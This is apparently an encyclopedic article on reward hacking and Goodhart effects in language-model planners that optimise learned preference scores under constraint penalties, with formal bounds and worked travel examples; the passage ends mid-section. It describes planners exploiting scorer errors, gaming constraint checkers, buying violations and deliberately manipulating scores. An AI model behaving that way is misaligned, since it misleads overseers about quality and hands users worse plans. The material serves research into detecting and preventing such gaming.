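# Reward hacking and Goodhart effects when a language-model planner optimises a learned preference score under hard constraints

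## What a language-model planner optimises, and how it can go wrong

A language-model planner uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text, to turn a request into a sequence of steps. The request may concern a journey, a day of meetings or a robot's chores. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook definition. A planning problem consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a starting state and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state.

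That definition determines whether a plan works, but not how good it is. Most requests have many workable answers, and people prefer some of them for reasons they cannot easily write down. Developers therefore train a second model to predict human preferences and have the planner search for plans that this model scores highly. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces RLHF to the need to solve problems that are hard to specify. The score only approximates what people want, so a planner that searches hard enough for high scores may find plans that score well because of errors in the preference model.

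If a traveller asks for five days in Lisbon, for example, the planner writes an itinerary that covers lodging, sights, meals and transport. A model trained on people's choices between itineraries, called the scorer, then gives the itinerary a learned score. This number predicts how much travellers would like the trip. The itinerary's true value is how good the trip is by the preferences the scorer was meant to capture, and usually nobody can observe it directly.

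A hard constraint is a requirement that a plan must meet to be acceptable, however attractive the rest of the plan is. For the Lisbon trip, the cost must stay within the budget, the flights must fit the dates, and each museum must be open when the traveller arrives. A constraint checker, usually an ordinary program, tests the itinerary against these rules as someone has encoded them. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) describes a narrower usage in the travel benchmark TravelPlanner, where "hard constraints" are only the ones the user states, such as the budget or the type of room, and common-sense constraints form a separate class. The wider sense suits the Lisbon trip better because the museums must be open whether or not the traveller mentioned opening hours.

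### How a scorer learns from comparisons

People struggle to put a number on an itinerary but can usually say which of two they would rather take. The standard recipe therefore starts from pairs. For two plans A and B written for the same request, it assumes that the probability of a person choosing A depends on the scores R(A) and R(B) as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

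This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scorer so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made, by minimising the sum of −log P over all the recorded choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. It compared the method to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. It also allowed for human error by assuming that one answer in ten is random, because the formula alone gives almost no probability to a mistaken choice between two very unequal options.

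The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every Lisbon itinerary does not change any predicted choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. The score therefore has no natural zero. A Lisbon trip and a Kyoto trip with the same score are not necessarily equally good, and a rule such as "accept anything above zero" is meaningless until someone chooses a zero point.

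The training comparisons also limit what a scorer can learn, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the source of the rejected answers determines which distinctions it can pick up. Suppose every itinerary in the training pairs came from a competent planner, so none crammed nine famous sights into one morning. The scorer would then have plenty of evidence that travellers like famous sights but none about how many are too many. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers also train the scorer to compare given alternatives but then use it as an optimisation target. A scorer can be accurate on ordinary pairs and badly wrong about the plans that a search for high scores finds.

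A scorer, usually called a reward model, may rate the whole itinerary at once or each step in turn. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls these two kinds outcome and process reward models. An outcome model takes the request and the finished plan and returns one number. A process model takes the request, the steps so far and the next step, and returns a number for that step, so it can show which day of a trip is weak. Using a process model also requires a rule for combining the step scores. Taking the minimum judges a trip by its worst day. A sum lets one very good day make up for a poor one and, if every stop has a positive score, favours itineraries with more stops. Some process models are trained to judge whether a step is sound in itself, others to predict whether it is likely to lead to a good result. An expensive dinner on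 the first night may score well by the first standard and poorly by the second.

### The objective

With a scorer and a constraint checker in hand, the developer can combine them in one formula:

F(x) = R(x) − Σᵢ γᵢ gᵢ(x)

Here x is a complete plan and R(x) is its learned score. Each gᵢ(x) measures how badly the plan breaks constraint i according to the checker. It is zero if the plan complies, and otherwise either one or an amount that grows with the breach, such as the sum by which the trip exceeds the budget. The penalty weight γᵢ is the positive number of points subtracted from the learned score per unit of violation. *Constrained Human Preference Alignment for Natural Language Planning with LLMs* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for travel and scheduling tasks. Its R(x) is a sum of step scores, and it has three penalty terms, for feasibility in the environment, common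 sense and hard constraints.

With a finite penalty weight, a plan that breaks a hard constraint can still win if its learned score is high enough to outweigh the penalty. A feasibility gate prevents this by rejecting any plan that fails the checker, whatever its learned score. The gate is closer to the ordinary meaning of "must", and *ChinaTravel* (2024), a travel-planning benchmark, similarly holds that comparing plans by preference makes sense only once they satisfy the constraints. But when every draft breaks some rule, a gate rejects them all equally, while penalties can still guide the search by ranking near misses above hopeless plans.

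Penalties also require more of the scorer than ranking does. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a scorer must order answers correctly but need not recover their true values. That is enough for picking the best of several plans when all of them obey the rules. Once the formula subtracts penalties, the size of the gaps between scores matters too. Doubling every learned score keeps the itineraries in the same order but halves the effect of a given budget penalty.

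### Three ways to search for a high score

Best-of-N is the simplest method. The planner drafts N itineraries independently, and a program computes F for each and selects the one with the highest value. The language model doesn't change, so the selected itinerary is always one it could have written without this process, though perhaps only rarely.

In repeated revision, the language model uses the evaluation of one plan to write the next. In the trip-planning experiments of *LLMPC* (2025), a program lists the constraints the current plan violates, and the language model uses the list to propose a new plan, round after round. The feedback can also come from the scorer. Zhou and colleagues flag fragments of a plan that break a constraint or score poorly and have a language model rewrite them. Their procedure keeps a population of plans and sometimes merges good fragments from two of them, an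 evolutionary kind of search that *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) also applies to travel planning. Because each draft builds on an earlier one, revision can reach itineraries that the model would almost never produce in a single attempt.

Reinforcement learning changes the planner itself. The planner writes itineraries for many requests, each itinerary receives its F, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that high-scoring plans become more likely. Developers commonly add a term that holds the planner near its starting point. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, with F in the place of the reward, training maximises

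J(π) = E[F(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the planner under training, π₀ the planner before training, and E[F(x)] the average of F over the plans that π writes. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over those same plans. It is zero when the two planners behave identically and grows as the trained one comes to favour plans that the original would seldom have written. The number β sets how much such a departure costs. This term restrains the planner's drift and has nothing to do with the traveller's rules: an original planner that often overspent would incur no KL cost by continuing to do so.

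Search strength is how hard the planner selects for a high score. It increases with more candidates in best-of-N, more rounds in revision, and more training in reinforcement learning. When best-of-N or revision exploits an error in the scorer, it affects the current request, but reinforcement learning can train the planner to repeat the exploit, so that it recurs in the first draft for the next traveller.

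### Goodhart's law, overoptimisation and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is older than language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A Goodhart effect is any weakening of the link between a measure and its goal caused by optimising the measure. The effect need not be harmful. If the learned score rises steeply while the trips get only slightly better, the link has weakened, but the traveller is still better off.

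Gao and colleagues use "overoptimisation" to mean optimising a learned model so far that the true objective suffers. On a graph with search strength on the horizontal axis, it is the range where the learned score still rises while the true value falls.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the scorer's designers would not endorse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly describes it as behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the few formal definitions. It calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if the proxy ranks two ways of behaving in one order and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. Its example of a robot cleaning a house with three equally important rooms shows that an incomplete proxy is not always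 hackable. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two would be better. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though it still ignores the kitchen.

A proxy can be hackable in this sense even if a search never reaches the reversal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines when reward hacking has occurred. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some starting policy, and optimising the proxy must bring the true reward below what that policy achieved. The correlation requirement excludes measures that were never reasonable proxies, such as the exact opposite of what someone wants. This definition is stricter than overoptimisation. A planner is overoptimised once its trips have begun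 to deteriorate from their best, but reward hacking occurs only when they become worse than the ones it wrote at the outset.

### Three failures that look alike from the score

When a planner optimises F, the traveller can end up with a bad trip in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

The planner may break a rule because the learned score outweighs the penalty, which is called a bought violation. For example, the scorer might rate a Lisbon itinerary so highly for its hotel with a river view that its total score F is still the highest after the deduction for overspending. The traveller then gets a trip they cannot afford, even though the checker correctly reported the breach. To identify a bought violation, an investigator needs the learned score R(x) and each constraint result gᵢ(x) separately, for both the winning plan and the rejected ones. These must show that the winning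 plan failed a check and that a plan that passed them all was among the candidates and lost. If no candidate passed, the planner failed to find a feasible trip, and changing the penalty weight would not have helped. A feasibility gate prevents bought violations by construction, because it rejects any plan that fails a check, whatever its score.

Constraint checking does not prevent scorer exploitation, in which an itinerary satisfies every constraint but owes its score to the scorer's mistakes. For example, every day of a trip may be affordable and every museum open, but the plan is full of famous sights described in glowing prose. It scores well because such plans did well in the training comparisons, although the traveller would have enjoyed a plainer one more. Detecting this requires evidence from outside the search. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out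 human judgments along with adversarial prompts and other tests. For a planner, people or a held-out judge not used in search or training can compare constraint-satisfying plans for the same requests at several levels of search strength. One overrated itinerary shows only that the scorer makes mistakes. If the judges' preference for the plans stalls or reverses as the search gets stronger, while the learned score keeps rising, then the search is exploiting those mistakes.

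The remaining possibility is a checker gap, where the rule the program tests is slightly different from the one the traveller meant. If the budget check adds up only the prices listed in the plan, an itinerary can pass by leaving the airport transfer unpriced. If the opening-hours check covers only the day, it will pass a visit ten minutes before closing. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a case from TravelPlanner in which a model in training learned to give the same response to every request because that response reliably earned the points for the easy constraints. A plan that passes the program but fails an independent audit, with real prices and a call to the museum, is evidence of a checker gap. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints in reinforcement learning generally move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints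 and their weights.

A rising learned score is not evidence for any of these. In best-of-N without penalties or a gate, the selected plan's score cannot fall as N grows, because drawing another candidate never lowers the highest score in the pool. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) observes that optimising against a fixed learned scorer almost always raises that scorer's score, whether or not the true score improves. The curve could therefore look the same whether the trips were getting better, breaking the budget or only exploiting the scorer's errors. Plotting F instead of R does not help much, because a large enough gain in R hides a growing penalty, and F depends on the same scorer and checker whose reliability is in doubt. The share of plans that pass the checker is more informative, but only about violations that the planner accepts in exchange for a higher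 R. It can reach 100 per cent while the planner exploits the scorer, the checker or both.

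## Theory: how searching for a high score magnifies the scorer's errors

Decision analysts described the basic problem before language-model planners existed. A company that ranks investments by estimated profit and takes the top one will, on average, earn less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first when its estimate happens to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name.

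In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The largest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the top option and believes its estimate gets 0.85 less than expected on average. With thirty options, this disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, when the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are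 0.07 and 98 per cent.

A planner that keeps its highest-scoring draft is in the same position. Write the learned score as R(x) = V(x) + e(x), where V(x) is the plan's true value and e(x) the scorer's error. Suppose that, across the planner's drafts for one request, value and error are independent normal variables with a variance of one, both measured from their averages. The expected value of a draft that scores r above average is then

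E[V | R = r] = r · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)) = r/2

A plan that scores 3 above average has an expected value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 points are noise. The traveller can expect a worse plan than the score indicates, but still a better one than an average draft. A plan that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. Noise of this kind reduces the gain from searching but never reverses it.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with prior knowledge about the options, which lowers high estimates. In the example, it halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction changes the choice only when the scorer is more reliable on some plans than on others. Suppose the error variance is 0.25 for a conventional city itinerary and 1 for an unusual one. If the conventional trip scores 2.5 and the unusual one 3, their expected values are 2.0 and 1.5, so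 the planner should choose the conventional trip despite its lower score. But a developer must know the error variances to apply the correction, and a scorer that returns a single number does not provide them.

### When noise cancels the whole gain

The halving rule depends on the errors being normally distributed. Suppose the scorer is exactly right about 999 drafts in every 1,000, but adds a random bonus of between 100 and 1,000 points to the other because of a quirk of wording unrelated to quality. Let the true values be normal with a standard deviation of one. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts has an expected true value 1.74 above average, because so small a pool rarely contains a bonus. With 256 drafts the figure rises to 2.19, but it falls to 1.19 with 1,000 and 0.06 with 4,096. Almost every pool of 4,096 contains a draft with a bonus, and such a draft gets the top score regardless of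 its true value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results for errors that are independent of a plan's value. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of value, the average value of plans scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all drafts as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected plans grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

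Heavy tails also undermine the KL term that developers use to keep a planner near its starting point during reinforcement learning. If the chance of an error exceeding t is 1/t³, one draft in a billion is overrated by more than 1,000 points. A planner that learns to write such drafts one time in a hundred raises its average score by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). If it instead learns to write drafts overrated by a million points one time in 100,000, it gains as much with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, each of these changes would require a divergence of about 10 nats. The average trip hardly changes, since the planner writes its usual itineraries the rest of the time. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the score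 is very high but the value is no greater than the original planner achieved. They prove that such planners exist but not that training finds them, and they think it more likely that score and KL divergence would grow together.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, did not appear to have heavy-tailed scores. Starling's scores were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. They could search only a tiny part of the space, the texts were not travel plans, and the tail of the error has to be inferred from the scores they measured. Still, independent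 heavy-tailed noise is not the most likely explanation when a planner's output gets worse.

### Errors that lie where search leads

If the scorer's errors are independent of value, best-of-N cannot do worse than picking a draft at random, however heavy the errors' tails are. A better draft is always at least as likely to win as a worse one, so selection favours value, even if only slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues count a result as reward hacking only if search produces trips worse than the planner's ordinary drafts, which can happen only if error and value are related.

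Even a mild relation between a plan's value and the scorer's error can stop value from growing without limit as the score rises. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The scorer makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on plans within one standard deviation of the average, and is exact on all others. Neither value nor error is heavy-tailed, and the error averages zero at every level of value. Yet a score of 6 almost always belongs to a middling plan with a lucky error, because a plan truly worth 6 is more than 100,000 times rarer. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting value of the selected plans as zero. A direct calculation gives one, because plans at the upper edge of the middling band need the smallest error to reach a very high score, but either way the value stops growing. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this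 kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimisation although reward models appear light-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal treatment that does not assume independence.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the possible mechanisms into four kinds. One of them, regressional Goodhart, is the optimiser's curse, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. They consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. Their model uses normal noise, but independent heavy-tailed noise also belongs in this category and is its most damaging form.

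Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches plans unlike those on which the score tracked its goal. Suppose a morning with k famous sights is worth k(8 − k) points to a traveller, which peaks at four sights. A scorer that learned from mornings with one to three sights could fit a straight line rising about four points per sight. It would rank those mornings correctly but give a morning with nine sights 39 points, when the true value is −9. *Embedded Agency* (2019) regards regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian correction handles it, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

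Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Careful planners may write longer itineraries, so length predicts quality in the training comparisons, but adding adjectives to a careless itinerary does not improve the trip. Gao and colleagues give answer length as their example and expect selection on it to look much like regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "causal Goodhart" for interventions. By their definition, best-of-N only selects among existing drafts, whereas a language model that rewrites a draft to lengthen it intervenes.

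Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, such as a hotel that words its listing to appeal to the scorer or a planner that deliberately manipulates its score. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that their results might not extend to stronger models.

### Measuring search strength

For best-of-N, the usual measure of search strength is the KL divergence between the plans it selects and the planner's ordinary drafts:

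KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

Earlier papers treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. If a planner can produce only two outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the planner is unlikely to write the same output twice among its N drafts, which is true of full itineraries in prose but not of a scheduling assistant choosing among ten meeting slots. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound under weaker assumptions and shows that equality holds if every output has a different score and the scores vary continuously.

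The divergence measures how far selection has moved, while the damage depends on how large an error it can pick up. Suppose the errors on N drafts are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any positive number t,

exp(t · E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(t · max e)] ≤ N · exp(t²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of N positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max e] ≤ (log N)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log N)/σ, which yields

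E[max e] ≤ σ√(2 log N)

The argument never uses independence between the drafts, so the bound also covers near-duplicates.

| | N = 16 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of best-of-N, at most (nats) | 1.84 | 4.55 |
| Average largest error, independent normal errors | 1.77σ | 2.83σ |
| Upper bound σ√(2 log N) | 2.35σ | 3.33σ |

Generating sixteen times as many drafts therefore raises the largest normal error by only about 60 per cent. In the opening example, where half of any score advantage is real, the best of 16 drafts is worth 1.25 above average and the best of 256 is worth 2.0.

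The largest error can grow faster with the number of drafts when errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that the largest of N errors grows at most like (log N)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal errors, 1 for exponential ones and below 1 for heavy tails. Going from 16 to 256 drafts doubles log N, which multiplies this term by about 1.4 for normal errors, 2 for exponential ones and 4 when θ is one half.

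Unlike KL-penalised training, best-of-N cannot make any plan more than N times as likely as before, because a plan can win only if it appears among the N drafts. An exploit with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in a single draft therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being selected, even at N = 256. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart, in which the score becomes extremely large while the KL divergence stays close to zero. For training, they propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a plan's probability more heavily and keeps the score bounded for the heavy tails they consider. Neither result guarantees better trips. In the bonus example above, best-of-N still lost nearly all its gain by 4,096 drafts.

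### A bound for the candidates at hand

These results depend on assumptions about the shape of the error distribution. Bakshi and Bose (2026) derive a bound in *Goodhart in the Planner* that needs only the distribution's spread. They developed it for robot planners, but the argument works for any pool of scored plans.

Take N candidates and let pᵢ be the probability of choosing candidate i. Define the weight wᵢ = N·pᵢ, which is one for every candidate if the planner chooses at random. The weights always average one. The predicted gain is the expected score of the chosen plan minus the average score in the pool:

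predicted gain = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) Rᵢ

The true gain has the same form with Vᵢ in place of Rᵢ. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors:

predicted gain − true gain = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) eᵢ

Because the terms wᵢ − 1 add up to zero, subtracting the average error ē from every eᵢ changes nothing. An error common to all the candidates is thus harmless. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an average of products by the sizes of the two factors, then gives

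|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σₑ · √χ²

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors across the pool, and χ² = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)² measures how far the choice is from random. Choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates gives √χ² = √(N − 1), which is 3.9 for 16 candidates and 16.0 for 256. Drawing at random from the highest-scoring quarter gives √3, or 1.7, for any pool size.

This bound is the tightest possible if we know only the spread of the scorer's errors, σₑ, because the two sides are equal when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight wᵢ − 1. The largest true gain the planner can guarantee is therefore the predicted gain minus σₑ√χ².

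The guarantee weakens quickly as the search covers more plans. Suppose the scores in a pool are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a spread of 0.5. The best of 16 plans has a predicted gain of 1.77 and an allowance for error of 1.94, so its guarantee is −0.17. For the best of 256, the predicted gain is 2.83 and the allowance is 7.98, so the guarantee is −5.2. This worst case occurs when the scorer is almost exactly right about 255 plans but overrates one terrible plan by 8 points, enough to put it first. The pool still looks unremarkable because score and value have a correlation of 0.88 across it.

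Such a pool is a worst case, and with normal errors the top plan would very probably be good. At N = 256, the 3.33σ figure applies to scattered noise, while the 16σ figure applies when the error is concentrated on the one plan the search selects. Developers have some reason to take the second case seriously when a planner actively looks for high scores.

### How hard to search

Bakshi and Bose's theorem follows from the same inequality. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the scores instead of the errors shows that the predicted gain is at most σ_R√χ², where σ_R is the spread of scores in the pool. If the errors can spread as widely as the scores, the allowance for error is always at least as large as the predicted gain. Every difference in score could then be an error, so no selection method can guarantee an improvement over choosing at random, which guarantees a gain of zero.

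When the errors spread less widely than the scores, some search is worthwhile. The predicted gain has diminishing returns as √χ² grows, while the allowance for error rises in a straight line, so the guarantee climbs to a single peak and then falls. In the pool of 256, a random draw from the top 64 plans has a predicted gain of 1.27 and an allowance of 0.87. It guarantees a gain of 0.4, where taking the top plan guaranteed nothing. The optimal rule gives no weight to plans below a cut-off c and weights the others by how far they exceed it:

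wᵢ = max(0, (Rᵢ − c)/λ)

A lower temperature λ means harder search, and the guarantee peaks where λ√χ² equals the error spread. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also supports moderate search. It analyses a soft version of best-of-N and finds, in theory and in experiments, that when overoptimisation occurs, softer selection does better under some conditions than taking the top candidate.

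Bakshi and Bose's robots carry out a weighted average of the candidate movements, but a travel planner cannot average a weekend in Sintra with a weekend in Porto. To follow the rule, it would have to draw one plan at random according to the weights, and the guarantee would apply to the average over many draws, not to each traveller. A developer must also know the spread of the scorer's errors on the planner's own candidates. Bakshi and Bose found that accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test of a scorer, does not predict this spread.

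Preference data do not fix the units of the score, so Bakshi and Bose use a least-squares fit to express true value in the scorer's units. The error spread is then σ_R√(1 − ρ²), where σ_R is the score spread and ρ is the correlation between score and value across the candidates. A selection rule can guarantee some gain exactly when ρ is positive. But when ρ = 0.2, the error spread is 98 per cent of the score spread, so the guaranteed gain is tiny and only very gentle search achieves it.

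A positive correlation across the whole pool does not justify ever harder search. Suppose the planner chooses plans with probabilities proportional to exp(ηR), so that a larger η means harder search. The expected true value is then

E_η[V] = Σᵢ Vᵢ exp(ηRᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(ηRᵢ)

and differentiating the quotient with respect to η gives

dE_η[V]/dη = E_η[V·R] − E_η[V]·E_η[R] = Cov_η(V, R)

Because the covariance uses the current selection probabilities, true value rises only while score and value are positively correlated among the plans the search currently favours. In the sightseeing example, the two rise together as long as most of the weight is on mornings with up to four sights. Once the search favours mornings with five or more, each further increase in η makes the trip worse. The turning point depends on how the scorer ranks the plans the planner favours. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large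 Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for best-of-N and some related methods, true value changes direction at most once under certain conditions.

### What revision changes

The best-of-N formula assumes N independent drafts from an unchanging planner. A planner that revises its work violates this assumption, because the drafts in each round depend on which earlier drafts scored well. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this evolutionary form of selection in a footnote and leave it out of their basic model, but it describes Zhou and colleagues' procedure well.

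The difference can be very large, even when both methods score 160 plans. One planner picks the best of 160 independent drafts. Another runs ten rounds of 16 drafts, rewriting the best draft of each round for the next. Best-of-160 has a KL divergence of at most 4.1 nats and can make a plan at most 160 times as likely. For the ten rounds, the natural baseline is the same process with a randomly chosen draft kept each round. Relative to that baseline, each round can add up to 1.84 nats, for a total of about 18, and the process can make a plan up to 16¹⁰ (roughly a trillion) times as likely. These are upper limits, and ten rounds of minor edits would fall far below them. If the language model also reads the scores or a written critique, the drafts themselves change in response to the scorer, so even this baseline no longer describes how they are generated.

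Bakshi and Bose's bound holds within each round because it applies to any pool of drafts. However, it compares the chosen draft with the rest of that round's pool, not with the drafts the planner began with. The total change in value over several rounds is the sum of the gains from selection and the changes from rewriting, and the bound covers only the selection gains. Bakshi and Bose give a similar decomposition for robots that replan after every movement. Their guarantee again covers only the selection terms, although the scorer also influences which situations the robot reaches.

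Suppose the feedback on the Lisbon trip amounts to "more famous sights" in each round. The chosen draft could really be the best in its round every time, even as each rewrite makes all the drafts more crowded. The spread of the scorer's errors can also change between rounds. A developer who measured it on first-round drafts, with two or three sights a morning, would know little about the scorer's errors on round-ten drafts and would need people to judge those drafts too.

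## Theory: what penalties and hard constraints change

Suppose a planner has drafted three itineraries for a traveller with a fixed budget, and only itinerary C overspends.

| Itinerary | True value | Learned score | Violation | F with penalty weight 1 | F with penalty weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the planner picks C, which violates the constraint but scores high enough to outweigh the penalty. With a weight of 5, it picks B, which the traveller can afford but would enjoy less than A. The choice switches at 1.5, which is C's lead over B in learned score. No weight makes the planner pick A, because A and B both comply with the constraint and the scorer overrates B by 3.5 points. A larger penalty can prevent the violation but doesn't correct the scorer's error. *Uncertainty-Aware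 Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning with safety constraints.

### How large a penalty must be

Let x* be the feasible plan with the highest learned score. An infeasible plan x loses to it when R(x) − γg(x) < R(x*). This must hold for every infeasible plan the search might find, so the penalty weight has to satisfy

γ > max [R(x) − R(x*)] / g(x), taken over all infeasible x

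In the example this is (10 − 8.5)/1, or 1.5. *Towards an Automatic Framework for Solving Optimization Problems with Quantum Computers* (2024) gives the same condition for minimisation problems. The exact threshold is hard to compute because it depends on the best feasible plan, which is what the planner is trying to find. *Alleviating the quantum Big-M problem* (Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding the smallest sufficient weight is NP-hard for a broad class of discrete problems, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

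A cruder condition is easier to check. If R_max is an upper limit on the learned score, x₀ is any feasible plan already in hand, and g_min is the smallest violation an infeasible plan can have, then it is enough that

γ > (R_max − R(x₀)) / g_min

*A Quantum Constraint Generation Framework for Binary Linear Programs* (2025) derives such a bound by dividing the largest score advantage by the smallest violation. With several constraints, each weight multiplied by the smallest violation of its constraint must exceed the largest score advantage, since an infeasible plan breaks at least one constraint.

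The smallest possible violation depends on the checker's units. If g counts broken rules, the smallest violation is 1. If g measures overspending in euros, the smallest violation is €0.01, so the penalty must exceed 150 points per euro to outweigh a score lead of 1.5. At that rate, a trip €100 over budget loses more than 15,000 points. A flat penalty for any violation avoids this problem.

No fixed penalty weight γ is safe if the score has no upper limit, because an infeasible plan with a violation of 1 beats x* once its score exceeds R(x*) + γ. Bradley–Terry training sets no limit because it fits only differences between scores. The danger also grows with search strength when infeasible plans have more extreme scores. Suppose feasible and infeasible drafts both have normally distributed scores with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 1 for feasible drafts and 2 for infeasible ones.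 With 16 drafts of each kind, the highest-scoring infeasible draft leads the highest-scoring feasible one by about 1.8 points on average. With 256 of each, the average lead is about 2.8. Clipping scores to, say, the range from −10 to 10 limits any lead to 20, but all plans above the upper limit then tie.

In Google's AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score on an evaluation function. Google Cloud's guide for customers, *Reward hacking prevention*, lists "constraint penalty ignoring" among the risks: when the objective is a score minus a weighted penalty, AlphaEvolve may produce programs that break the constraints because the gain in score exceeds the penalty. The guide gives no figures for how often this happens. Google advises raising the weight substantially and, if the behaviour persists, stating in the problem description that solutions violating the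 constraint are invalid regardless of score. This instruction may change what the language model proposes, but it does not change how the evaluation function ranks the results.

In best-of-N, developers can safely set an enormous penalty weight, because every weight above the threshold selects the same plan. Other search methods can do worse when the weight is too large. Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers*, varied the weight on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, specialised hardware for discrete optimisation. At low weights it returned mostly infeasible solutions. Above a transition point most solutions were feasible, but their average quality fell as the weight rose further, and the range of good weights narrowed as the problems grew. A planner that revises its drafts could have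 a similar problem, since a huge penalty would stop it from keeping a draft that is €10 over budget as a step towards a better plan within budget.

### Fixed weights, adjustable weights and gates

Instead of guessing the weight, a developer can let training adjust it. In the Lagrangian method, the weight rises while the average violation exceeds a chosen limit d and falls while it is below:

γ ← max(0, γ + η(E[g(x)] − d))

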